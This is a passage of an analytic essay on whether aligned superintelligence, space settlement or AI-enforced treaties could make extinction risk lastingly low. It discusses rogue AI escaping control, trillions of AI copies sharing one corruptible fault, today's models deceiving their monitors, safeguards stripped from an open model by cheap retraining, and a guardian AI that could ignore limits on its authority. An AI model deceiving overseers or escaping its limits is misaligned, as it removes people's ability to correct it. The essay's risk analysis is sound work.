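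Settling space could also add to the danger. *Not so dark skies*, a critical article in The Space Review, describes the geopolitical argument that the political scientist Daniel Deudney makes in his book *Dark Skies*. Deudney concludes that settlement is so likely to exterminate humanity or do other serious harm that people should not attempt it for at least several centuries. Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, likewise concludes that spreading through the universe could make humanity's destruction more likely. According to *Thomas Hobbes in space* (2018), a blog post on a related paper by Torres, the main fear is catastrophic war between settled worlds, which would be too far apart for a common government to keep the peace.

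Rendall replies that the same distances would make war difficult and mostly pointless. He compares space to South America, where barriers such as the Amazon may have kept countries from fighting and left them with less to fight about. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that Torres's picture of space is "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there. Both sides are reasoning about societies nobody has seen, and Rendall concedes that settling space might create worse risks than those we already face.

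In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, written a week later, Rendall put the chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival at perhaps 5% or 10%. That something could be a benign superintelligence, space settlement or a development nobody foresees. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called the figure a subjective judgement. A 5% chance of lasting safety would make the future very valuable in expectation, even if it came thousands of years from now. But it would make *this* century special only if safety came soon, and settlement is unlikely to bring it soon unless very capable machines do most of the work.

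## How could aligned superintelligence make the world lastingly safe?

A benign superintelligence is the only item on Rendall's list that might make humanity safe soon, and critics have examined it least. Thorstad's case against the time of perils hypothesis leaves out AI, so it does not apply to the version of the hypothesis that the AI argument depends on.

In a later podcast interview, *David Thorstad*, Pierson and Gibert asked Thorstad about this gap. He replied that nobody had set out the AI route in a paper, and that the longest discussion he could find was a forum comment of one or two paragraphs. He said that answering it would be "fighting speculation with speculation". He also gave a reason to doubt any version of the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires risk to fall by four or five orders of magnitude, but the people who expect this fall usually attribute today's danger to the growing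 power of technology, which will presumably keep growing.

Speaking to the podcaster Jacob Haimes in October 2025, Thorstad again criticised the idea that AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. If he is right, there may be no superintelligence to keep the world safe either.

Thorstad's point about technology is a fair demand for an explanation. The forum comment he probably had in mind offers one.

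### Shulman's seven reasons

In September 2022, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of AI, posted a comment listing seven developments that should bring existential risk close to zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He was replying to *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum essay which argues that a substantial risk of catastrophe will always remain. The EA Forum entry on the time of perils reproduces his list.

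| Development | How it would lower the risk |
|---|---|
| Wealth and better technology | Natural disasters could no longer destroy civilisation |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | New diseases could not spread |
| Advanced technology in neutral countries | They could live through a nuclear winter, the cold and dark that smoke from burning cities might cause |
| Cheap local production | Short supply chains could regrow after a disaster |
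| Space settlement | A local disaster would not reach everyone |
| Aligned AI | It would block hostile AI and many other threats |
| Stable policies | AI police could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years |

Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a lastingly safe state. He estimates the remaining risk at around one in a million per century, about as likely as an encounter with an alien civilisation. This sets aside the possibility that we live in a simulation that its makers might switch off. If the AI transition carries a 10% risk, cutting risk by the same proportion would then be worth 100,000 times as much during the transition as in a later century.

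The first five developments might arrive without superintelligence, though probably more slowly. They would do little to reduce the risk from AI, which makes up most of Ord's estimate for the next century. The argument therefore depends heavily on the last two.

### Disease and collapse

Shulman discusses the danger of disease in the most detail. In *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), he argues that detection and physical barriers could together end the threat of natural and engineered pandemics. Machines that read genetic material can find organisms nobody has seen before. If the machines keep getting cheaper, they could monitor sewage, airports and eventually individual homes, and people could isolate an infection before it spread. In the Italian town of Vò, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, tests of the whole population found that 3% were infected.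 Ten days later the figure was 0.3%, and it then fell to zero.

These defences, such as filters in ventilation systems, work without anyone knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. That is a large advantage, because scientists who study possible attacks to prevent them may discover something that attackers can use. Installing filters reveals much less that would help an attacker.

The main obstacle is cost. Laboratories at the highest level of biological safety, where staff wear pressurised suits and go through heavy sterilisation, cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot. People in Britain have about 800 square feet of housing each, so building homes to that standard would cost between half a million and a million dollars per person, not counting workplaces or farms. Shulman expects mass production to cut the price severalfold. He guesses that some rich countries could manage even with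 today's technology if they had years of warning and mobilised as they did in the Second World War, but he doesn't expect them to do that for a speculative threat. But if AI and robots made the world many times richer, people might seal their buildings just to have cleaner air.

This is a good answer to Thorstad's point about technology, at least for disease. Progress makes pathogens easier to design, but it also makes people rich enough to afford defences that work against all of them. One risk is that better protective equipment could make bioweapons research less frightening for the people who do it. Shulman says only that advances in biotechnology will *plausibly* favour defenders in the end, and a weapon that defeated every defence would undermine this argument.

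Cheap local production would help after a disaster. Modern factories depend on parts from all over the world, so the survivors of a nuclear war might be unable to replace the machines that keep them alive. If people could make most goods locally from stored designs, one intact region could gradually rebuild the rest of the world. But a hostile superintelligence would not leave an intact region alone to rebuild.

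### Blocking hostile AI

A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* objected to Shulman's claim that aligned AI would block hostile AI. The commenter asked why anyone should expect aligned AI to fend off attacks more than 99.9% of the time, and guessed that failures could keep extinction risk at 1–5% per century.

Shulman replies that safety depends on which AI systems expand first. At present, a rogue AI that escaped control would have enormous room to expand, because the Solar System could support trillions of AI systems for every living person. If aligned systems had already expanded into that room, a rogue AI that appeared later would find no unclaimed energy to fuel explosive growth. It would also be vastly outnumbered by systems at least as capable, many of them working as police.

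This gives a reason to expect the danger from AI to peak and then fall. A rogue program that could be deadly in the first years of the transition could be nearly harmless a century later.

But the defenders would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose people or machines make a thousand serious attempts per century to launch a hostile AI. The resulting risk stays within 0.1% per century only if each attempt has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Reaching Shulman's figure of one in a million per century would require at most about a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt.

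Superior numbers could plausibly protect against a lone intruder, but they would help much less against a fault that the defenders shared. If trillions of defenders were copies of a few designs, someone who found a way to corrupt one might be able to corrupt them all.

### Treaties that machines enforce

War between states is a different problem, because states control the armies and the police. Shulman suggests that states could make binding treaties renouncing war with weapons of mass destruction, and have AI systems enforce them. The states would build and inspect these systems together. If all military equipment also ran on AI that every state had verified, a government that later changed its mind could not simply order an attack.

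Inspection would be the hardest part. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody yet has a dependable way to determine an AI's goals, and some of today's models deceive the people who monitor them. A government that joined before such a method existed might be trusting its survival to a system that a rival had secretly sabotaged. Better methods for checking alignment would also make such treaties easier to agree on.

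Shulman has a more general reason for optimism. He expects the world to end up in some stable situation, "bouncing around until it does". That may well be right, but safety is only one of the possible stable situations. Suppose that in each century an unsettled world has a 5% chance of becoming permanently safe, a 4% chance of falling under a permanent tyranny and a 1% chance of extinction. It would take ten centuries to settle, on average, and would end up safe only half the time. The dangerous period would also be too long for this century to stand out. The AI argument works only if superintelligence settles the world much faster than this and makes it safe.

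### A single order at the top

A singleton could settle them faster. *What is lock-in* traces the term to a 2005 paper by Bostrom. A democratic world government or a system of treaties could be a singleton if it could enforce its rules everywhere and nobody could overthrow it. Shulman's AI-enforced treaties might grow into one even if countries kept their own governments and ran most of their own affairs.

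A singleton would lower risk mainly by ending the rivalry that leads great powers to build weapons none of them wants. It could choose not to build such weapons and stop anyone else from building them. It could also delay a dangerous technology until people had a defence ready, which is difficult for competing countries.

A singleton would also remove a protection that a divided world has. If one of 200 governments makes a terrible mistake, the others may be able to contain it, but a singleton's mistake would affect everyone, and nobody outside it could correct it. A world with a singleton could therefore be safe only if the singleton had good judgment. Whether the world could be safe without one is a separate question.

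### Why might the protection last?

If a superintelligence stopped protecting the world after a thousand years, it would only have postponed the danger. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that institutions run by AI could avoid the changes of leadership and values that transform human ones. They conclude that AI with general human-level abilities would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly far into the future, and to build institutions that would, with high probability, pursue those goals competently for at least millions of years and plausibly for trillions.

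This is a strong claim about what is possible, but it doesn't imply that anyone will build such an institution or that it would have good goals. The longest lifetimes also assume that no outside force destroys the institution. Finnveden and colleagues therefore imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create it and make it strong enough to defend itself.

An institution could use ordinary error correction to keep its goals unchanged. Suppose that it stores several copies of its goals, that each copy has a 1% chance of damage in any year, and that a yearly check restores every copy to the version most of them share. The check fails only if more than half of the copies are damaged in the same year. The chance of this is about 3 in 10,000 per year with three copies and about 4 in 10 billion with 11. With 21 copies, the goals would almost certainly survive a trillion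 years.

Whole AI systems could protect one another in a similar way. An institution could keep a copy of its original AI switched off in storage, and run it from time to time to judge whether the current system still served the original purpose. Human institutions can't consult their founders a thousand years later, but the stored copy would still have the same memories and loyalties.

However, the calculation assumes that copies fail independently. Extra copies don't protect against an error present in the goals from the beginning, or against an attack that works on every copy. If such failures had a 0.1% chance of happening each century, the institution would last only about 100,000 years on average, however many copies it kept.

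Preserving what a goal means is also harder than preserving the words or numbers that express it. A guardian that had to protect people for a million years would need to keep learning, and new knowledge could change how it applied its goals. For example, a goal of protecting human beings does not settle whether the guardian should protect a digital copy of a person, or descendants who have redesigned their own minds. The stored original could rule on such cases, but it might have to judge inventions it could not understand. If it trusted its better-informed successors to explain them, it would no longer be an independent check. Error correction prevents accidental changes to a goal, but it does not prevent changes in how the guardian interprets that goal.

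### What would have to go right?

Bernard lists five conditions for aligned AI to make the world lastingly safe. The AI must be able to solve other existential risks and stop hostile AI, and it must stay aligned, stay out of malicious hands and encounter no unforeseen danger. Each condition can fail in any century, and the chances of failure add up. To keep the total below 0.1% per century, the chance of failure per condition must average less than 0.02%.

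**Solving other risks.** Bernard points out that AI might be unable to prevent natural disasters such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts, but Ord's estimate for all natural risks, 0.01% per century, is already low enough. War between great powers is a more serious concern, and AI might increase the danger by speeding up arms races. Developers may also have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, which might leave it too weak to protect people.

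**Stopping hostile AI.** Shulman's argument about numbers applies once aligned AI has spread widely. Before that, an aligned system might have only a small lead over its rivals. Bernard reports that *AGI and Lock-In* considers a *dominant* aligned AI likely to withstand challenges from misaligned systems, but calls such claims speculative and notes that nobody knows how capable the aligned system would have to be. The condition is therefore most doubtful in the early years, when failure would also be most likely to cause a catastrophe.

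**Staying aligned.** An AI that is aligned at first might become misaligned later. *The discount rate is not zero* compares preventing this to guarding nuclear weapons, which people can never stop doing. Partly for this reason, the essay assumes a roughly constant rate of catastrophe and estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years. This implies a risk of about 1.2% per century, which is 12,000 times Shulman's figure. One commenter adds that such risks grow with the number of places where something can go wrong, so the danger from ten high-security laboratories might be acceptable even if a hundred would be too dangerous. This is a difficulty for Shulman's argument, because each of the trillions of AI systems that would overwhelm an intruder could itself be corrupted. Frequent checks by independently designed systems could reduce the problem, but people would have to keep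 those systems independent for as long as they relied on them.

**Staying out of malicious hands.** An AI can follow its developers' intentions perfectly and still be dangerous if those intentions are bad. Bernard's possible culprits include terrorists and people who use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without adding to it. Developers could build AI that refused harmful orders from anyone, including its owners. People would then depend less on the character of whoever controlled the AI and more on the AI's own judgment, so misalignment would be harder to correct.

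**Meeting no unforeseen danger.** Ord put the risk from unforeseen human-made dangers at about 3% for the next century. If that risk stayed the same while AI removed every other, total risk would fall only from 17% to 3% per century. Cutting total risk by a given fraction would then be worth less than six times as much now as later. A superintelligence would probably notice new dangers long before people did, but it might also discover technologies that create them. Bernard adds that even if there is a limit to what anyone can invent, some future inventions could threaten humanity's existence.

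The evidence is weakest for the last three conditions, because they have to hold for so long. A few decades of success would be only weak evidence that an AI could stay aligned for ten thousand years.

Some models assume that the danger ends. For example, Clancy's study of the returns to science treats extinction as impossible once transformative AI arrives. That simplification may be reasonable in a study of science funding over a shorter period. But because the model assumes there is no later risk, it isn't evidence that AI will make the world safe.

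### The price of a guardian

More power would make it easier for a guardian to meet several of these conditions, but would also make it more dangerous. It might have to watch everyone to catch one person secretly designing a pathogen or training a hostile AI. Bernard asks what freedoms people would have to give up for this protection, and at what point they should refuse. If technology came to favour attackers, the surveillance needed to stop them might be politically impossible, but a sufficiently powerful guardian could impose it anyway.

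The methods that would preserve good goals would work equally well for bad ones. A dictator who controlled the first superintelligence could store copies of an oppressive ideology, correct any errors in them and have loyal AI systems inspect one another for dissent. The resulting world might have almost no risk of extinction and still be an existential catastrophe.

People could try to limit the guardian to a few tasks, such as preventing global wars, engineered pandemics and hostile AI, and leave everything else to ordinary politics. They could also divide control among many countries, so that no government could redirect the system alone. Both precautions are sensible, but a guardian that needed many countries' consent might act too late, and one strong enough to shut down any weapons programme on Earth could probably ignore the limits on its authority if it stopped accepting them.

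Humanity might do better to wait before making any such arrangement permanent. Suppose humanity has survived the AI transition and faces a remaining extinction risk of 1% per century. A permanent guardian would end that risk, but it has a 20% chance of becoming a tyranny that makes the future worthless. If people install it immediately, they have an 80% chance of a good future. If they first spend a century improving the design and reduce the chance of tyranny to 10%, their chance of a good future is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%. A century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of tyranny by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

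This calculation assumes that the world is fairly safe without the guardian. If the extinction risk were 20% during the century of waiting, the same delay would lower the chance of a good future from 80% to 72%. People might then have good reason to accept a guardian before knowing whether they could trust it.

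## Could later technologies keep extinction risk high?

How long humanity can safely wait for a trustworthy guardian depends on what people and machines invent in the meantime. Thorstad objected that if the growing power of technology explains today's danger, further growth should make the world even more dangerous. Bostrom had already developed a detailed version of this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019).

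### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it has no way to uninvent a technology.

Humanity was lucky that a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a history in which physicists discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that history, closing every physics department would only have delayed the spread of the secret. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such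 people today.

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

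Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | Source of the danger | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation |
| 2b | Many people each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
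| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk of disaster by accident | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth |

A technology can cause a disaster even if no one intends harm, because people make mistakes. In 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. In 1942, physicists planning the first atomic bomb had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it would not, and luckily they were right.

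Bostrom argues that a general ability to withstand black balls would require policing so effective that hardly anyone could prepare an attack unnoticed, and global governance strong enough to restrain even great powers. The world would need both because a government that watches all its citizens can still start a war, and a lone terrorist could still prepare an attack even if governments kept their treaties with each other. As an example of such policing, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and that AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of the world's output. Bostrom made the name Orwellian on purpose, and leaves open whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny.

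Bostrom finds the alternatives weaker. Stopping all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular inventions is more realistic, but others may rediscover them. Improving people's motives might not help much either. He suggests that halving the number of people who want mass destruction might reduce the risk from easily made weapons by only 5–10%. Nobody knows in advance whether such a weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, and if it could kill everyone, it hardly matters whether 8,000 or 4,000 people would use it.

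Bostrom, however, defines "devastation" as any disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Humanity could survive several such disasters. He also defines a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the default outcome is existential catastrophe. The AI argument is seriously weakened only if something like this stronger version is true.

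A vulnerability can also end without extraordinary policing if people find an affordable way to stop a weapon from doing unacceptable damage. Shulman's air filters might do this for some engineered diseases. Bostrom's claim about policing and governance therefore concerns protection against whatever technologies people might invent. Particular weapons may have cheaper defenses, but if a weapon has none, the world stays vulnerable to it for as long as people can make it.

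Bostrom treats his hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems right, since nobody can examine technologies that haven't been invented yet. Even if the hypothesis is true, an aligned superintelligence might supply the missing policing and governance, perhaps through a singleton or AI-enforced treaties. But a world with aligned superintelligence and unchanged politics could remain very dangerous.

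### Alignment without safety

The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), argues that people who work on AI safety have neglected this possibility. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", a technology that could end humanity and that is cheap and easy to make and use. This is a more extreme case than Bostrom's black balls, which include expensive weapons that only states could build.

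His argument starts from the fact that a deep understanding of nature gives people power to do both good and harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, made modern electronics possible and also helped to produce nuclear weapons. Superintelligence would speed up discovery of every kind, so people might soon find a recipe for ruin that would otherwise have taken centuries to find. It would also reduce the skill and money needed to use one. An aligned system might refuse to help, but armies, open-source groups and others would want systems without such limits.

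Nielsen thinks these unrestricted systems would be easier to build, because understanding reality is a clearer target than obeying rules that people disagree about. Safeguards are also easy to remove. He cites research in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model and made it far more helpful with dangerous biology.

An AI takeover is only one way superintelligence could lead to extinction. If the technology gives its users enough destructive power, humanity is in danger whether or not the machines obey people. Nielsen therefore calls alignment a subsidiary goal. He compares the problem to fire safety, which requires changes to buildings and cities as well as safer matches.

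He also suspects that much alignment research has made things worse. One technique, training models on people's ratings of their answers, made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and its success helped start a race towards superintelligence. This criticism depends on how much later superintelligence would otherwise arrive, which nobody has measured. It also applies less to research that makes AI safer without making it more attractive to customers.

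Many people reply that society will adapt, as it did when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Nielsen accepts that adaptation will work well in the short term but fears that superintelligence will advance faster than institutions can. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected instead that if the world is heading for a singleton run by a superintelligence, the superintelligence's goals matter most, so alignment is the right aim after all.

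Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only a means to safety. But, as Byrnes points out, an aligned system powerful enough to stop everyone else from building unrestricted ones would remove the instability Nielsen describes. Nielsen's argument is strongest if many developers reach superintelligence at about the same time and none can stop the others.

### If many agents could end the world

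The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives a simple formula for this danger. Suppose that *E* people, groups or machines each have a weapon that can end civilisation, and that each has a probability *P* of using it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation survives for *y* years is:

(1 − *P*)<sup>*Ey*</sup>

If each of a billion agents has a one-in-a-billion chance per year of destroying civilisation, the total risk is about 63% per year. For *E* agents who each have a yearly chance *P*, the cumulative risk reaches one half after roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years, or about eight months in this case. Civilisation would be unlikely to last two years, even if almost every agent were peaceful for a lifetime.

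Restricting access helps a great deal if the remaining agents are no more dangerous than before:

| Agents with access | Yearly risk | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |

Restricting access could by itself bring the risk down to one in a million per century, Shulman's estimate for a safe world, only if no more than ten agents had access.

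The risk also depends on who those agents are. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), Sotos considers about 180,000 people who had each published at least five articles involving genetic techniques. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, there would be an even chance of catastrophe within 3.8 years. If only 2,755 individuals or organisations had the necessary resources, that period would rise to 251 years. But if one of the 2,755 had a 15% chance per year, it would fall to 4.2 years. Screening out the most dangerous people can therefore reduce the risk more than limiting how many have access.

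These figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts. Publishing papers on genetics does not give anyone the ability to end civilisation, and nobody knows of a weapon that would. Sotos also assumes that the weapon never fails. He counts civilisation as over when it can no longer send signals between stars, which might happen long before the last person dies.

The formula overstates the risk if the agents tend to become dangerous together. Suppose a billion AI systems are copies of one design with a hidden fault. In 999 years out of 1,000 the fault has no effect, but in the remaining year it gives each copy a one-in-a-million chance of using the weapon. Each copy's average chance is still one in a billion per year, yet the total yearly risk is about 0.1% rather than 63%, because nearly all the attacks fall in the same rare years. The risk over a century is still almost 10%.

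All the agents are also subject to the same laws of nature. If there is a 90% chance that no such weapon is possible, humanity has at least a 90% chance of never facing this danger, however many agents there are.

### What decides whether attack or defence wins?

Even a weapon that many people have is harmless if defenders can reliably stop it. The simplest way to measure their chances is to compare what each side must spend. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, defenders have the advantage. With an offense-dominant technology, attackers have the advantage because destroying is much cheaper or easier than protecting.

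Nielsen uses fire as an example. One person can start a fire for nothing and cause millions of dollars of damage. By an estimate he cites, the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion. So even after thousands of years of experience with fire, a rich country spends about five dollars on protection for every dollar it loses. People can tolerate this because no single fire threatens everyone.

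The balance between offense and defense can also change when both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives the example of a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border does little good because invaders can go around it, so completing it much more than doubles its value.

They apply the same idea to flaws in software. Suppose that a program has *N* flaws, that attackers find *A* of them at random, and that defenders independently find and fix *D*. On average, attackers are left with this many flaws that they can use:

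*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

If the program has ten flaws and each side finds one, attackers have 0.9 usable flaws on average. If each side finds five, they have 2.5. If each side finds nine, they have 0.9 again, and if both find all ten, they have none. Extra effort by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Defenders do better still if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

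The model's result is a reason to hope that AI will eventually favour defence, since AI could enormously increase the effort on both sides. But the result holds only if the number of weak points is limited and the defender wins wherever both sides are fully prepared. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets these conditions, because an attacker can keep adding missiles aimed at the same city. The model also treats the flaws that remain before defence gains the advantage as tolerable losses, which they would not be if a single one could lead to extinction.

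The risk therefore depends partly on whether defence has to succeed everywhere. Against ordinary weapons it does not, because an attacker would have to succeed against every refuge on Earth to cause extinction. Weapons that copy themselves remove much of this protection. Bostrom imagines a bomb and a disease that would each take a team of five people a year to make. Most cities would probably survive the bomb, but a single release of the disease could kill billions.

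Engineered organisms could threaten other species as well as people. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, in which every molecule would be the mirror image of the natural one. Some scientists think that immune systems would fail to recognise them, and that they might then spread unchecked and cause mass extinction. In 2024, researchers who had been working towards mirror life explained the danger publicly and gave up the work. This is encouraging, but voluntary restraint is much easier when only a few experts could do the work.

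Defenders also need time. Bostrom expects a worldwide surveillance system to take many years to build, but if a blogger explained how to misuse a newly published discovery, the world might have only days or hours to respond. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that the order of inventions matters for the same reason. Long-range missiles are much less dangerous if an effective shield already exists when they spread. People can also put Shulman's filters and sealed buildings in place in advance.

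In a war between settled worlds, the distance between them and the speed of the weapons would limit how much warning defenders could get. A one-kilogram object moving at a tenth of the speed of light carries about as much energy as a 100-kiloton nuclear bomb. If someone launched one at a settlement ten light years away, it would take 100 years to arrive. The light from the launch would take only ten, so settlers who could see it would have 90 years to prepare. If the object moved at 99% of the speed of light, they would have about five weeks. To avoid being hit, they would have to stop the object in that time or move somewhere the attacker could not have predicted.

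The extreme case comes from speculative physics. Physicists have examined whether a high-energy experiment could disturb empty space and start a change that would spread at almost the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. They found the chance completely negligible. Bostrom replies that a hidden error in the analysis is far more likely than such an event, so the real risk may be higher than the calculated one. No shield or warning would help against such a disaster. Nielsen calls recipes for ruin "dominant" if they are extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people have invented. The only protection might be to prevent the research that leads to them.

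### A flaw in HAWK

In a recent case from cryptography, AI strengthened attack and defence at once. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers wanted it to withstand future quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), an announcement by the US standards agency NIST, listed HAWK among the schemes still under consideration in May.

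By then, HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Two months later, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK that the model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped it organise its work. Claude found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that nobody had exploited. Exploiting it reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key for a small version of the scheme from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million.

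Larger versions remained impractical to break, and doubling the key size would have restored their security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, which larger keys would have removed. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), the designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the attack became public. They had known about the attack since June, when Anthropic sent it to them privately.

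As an attack, this is alarming because an AI and one non-specialist did in days what the reviewers had failed to do in years, for a sum that many criminal groups could afford. But the achievement was smaller than it appears. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that several earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week.

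It worked almost perfectly as a defence. Nobody was using HAWK, so its withdrawal harmed no one, and future standards will be safer if designers can test every proposal this way. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), thinks AI became good at breaking codes at nearly the best possible time, because the world is still choosing replacements for older public-key systems. He expects ciphers in which both parties share a secret key to hold up. He is less sure of public-key systems, which depend on a few mathematical problems that too few people have studied.

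The good outcome depended on who found the flaw and when. An attacker could have waited until banks and governments adopted HAWK before exploiting it, and Anthropic warns that ciphers already in use may contain flaws that AI will soon be able to find. People can replace a cipher with some effort, but they can't replace the human immune system or change a law of physics.

### Why the danger might still fade

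**Inventions may run out.** If the number of possible important technologies is limited, humanity will eventually find nearly all of them. Suppose that new technologies carry a 1% risk of extinction in the first century after the AI transition, and that this risk halves every century as discoveries become rarer. The risk per century would take 14 centuries to fall below one in a million, but the total risk over all time would be only about 2%. A superintelligence that made the same discoveries within a few decades could move most of that risk into the transition. The acceleration that Nielsen fears would then make the peak higher but shorter.

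However, even if invention ended, people would still know how to make the weapons already invented. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that one reason to expect safety after technological maturity is that few dangers would remain undiscovered. In 2019 he acknowledged that destruction might keep its advantage even then. Anyone who relies on this reply must show both that discovery will end soon and that the weapons known by then carry a combined risk of at most one in a million per century.

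**Defence may gain more from AI.** The HAWK case and the model of software flaws both give this reply some support, and better air filtering could give defenders a similar advantage against disease. But the required standard is as extreme as it was for blocking hostile AI. Against the billion agents in the example above, defenders could let through only about one attack in 100 million. They would also have to do this for every dangerous technology, because protection against disease would not stop a different kind of weapon. With ten such technologies, the risk from each would have to average one in ten million per century. Defences that work without identifying the threat have the best chance of meeting this standard, but nobody has yet shown that they exist for every kind of weapon or that people would install them in time.

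Distance between settlements may protect humanity from extinction. Sotos recommends treating each inhabited planet as a separate civilisation, because one attack would not usually destroy them all. With enough independent settlements, nearly all the remaining risk would come from things that could reach all of them, such as a hostile superintelligence or a change in empty space.

Anyone who argues that space settlement will lower extinction risk to one in a million per century must show that the dangers shared by all settlements are at least that unlikely, and that distant settlements will exist soon enough to keep the dangerous period short. Settling more worlds could increase the risk from physics experiments, since each new world would be another place where an experiment could go wrong. With a million settled worlds, the average chance of starting such a disaster would have to stay below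 one in a trillion per world per century.

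## Would many AI systems keep fighting, competing and changing their goals?

The danger from later technologies also depends on how often anyone has a reason to use them. Suppose several states and companies build superintelligence at about the same time, every system does what its owners want, and none can overpower the rest to form a singleton. Extinction risk could stay high even though the systems are aligned, because they might fight, because competition might favour those that do least for people, or because their goals might change as each generation of AI builds the next.

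### Why would capable agents fight?

A war destroys resources that both sides want, so some peaceful bargain would usually leave both better off. Suppose two powers dispute a prize worth 1, the stronger would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. The stronger power can expect 0.5 from war and the weaker one 0.3, so any split that gives the stronger power between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 that rational leaders may go to war anyway because they hide information from each other and can't always make promises that the other side has reason to believe.

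**Private information** can prevent a settlement. Suppose the stronger power has a secret weapon and puts its chance of winning at 85%, while its rival still believes the figure is 60%. The stronger power now rejects any share below 0.75, but the rival offers at most 0.7. Revealing the weapon might not help, because the rival could prepare against it, and claiming to have it without revealing it would look like a bluff.

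AI could make honest disclosure easier. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, suggests that advanced agents could prove their qualities by letting auditors inspect them directly. Similarly, an AI that two rivals both trusted could examine their arsenals, report only the odds of victory, and erase everything else it learned. But AI also makes strength harder to judge, because a better algorithm fits on a single drive and a state could multiply its AI workforce in hours. Some advantages also disappear once disclosed. For example, a state that had secretly broken its rival's codes could not mention this in negotiations, because the rival would change them.

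When nobody can enforce an agreement, two powers might both prefer to disarm but keep their weapons because each expects the other to cheat. Human alliances shift for the same reason. Bostrom thinks more advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps with technologies that scan minds and control motivation. Agents that could do this would not need an outside enforcer for their treaties.

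The same ability would also make threats binding. Suppose two equal powers each irrevocably program themselves to fight unless they get 70% of the prize, and each learns too late that the other has done the same. War is then certain, even though each would have accepted half. Agents that can commit quickly have a reason to commit before their rivals do, which leaves less time to find out what the rivals want.

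**Shifts in power.** Suppose two powers, one of them declining, share resources that yield one unit of value a year for ten years. In a war, each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the value still at stake. If the declining power attacks now, it has an even chance of taking everything, so it expects 5 − 1 = 4 units. From next year, its rival would have a 90% chance of winning and would refuse to leave it more than 0.2 units a year. Waiting would therefore give the declining power at most 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 units, even if its rival handed over this year's whole unit. So it attacks, although a permanent equal split would have given each side 5 units.

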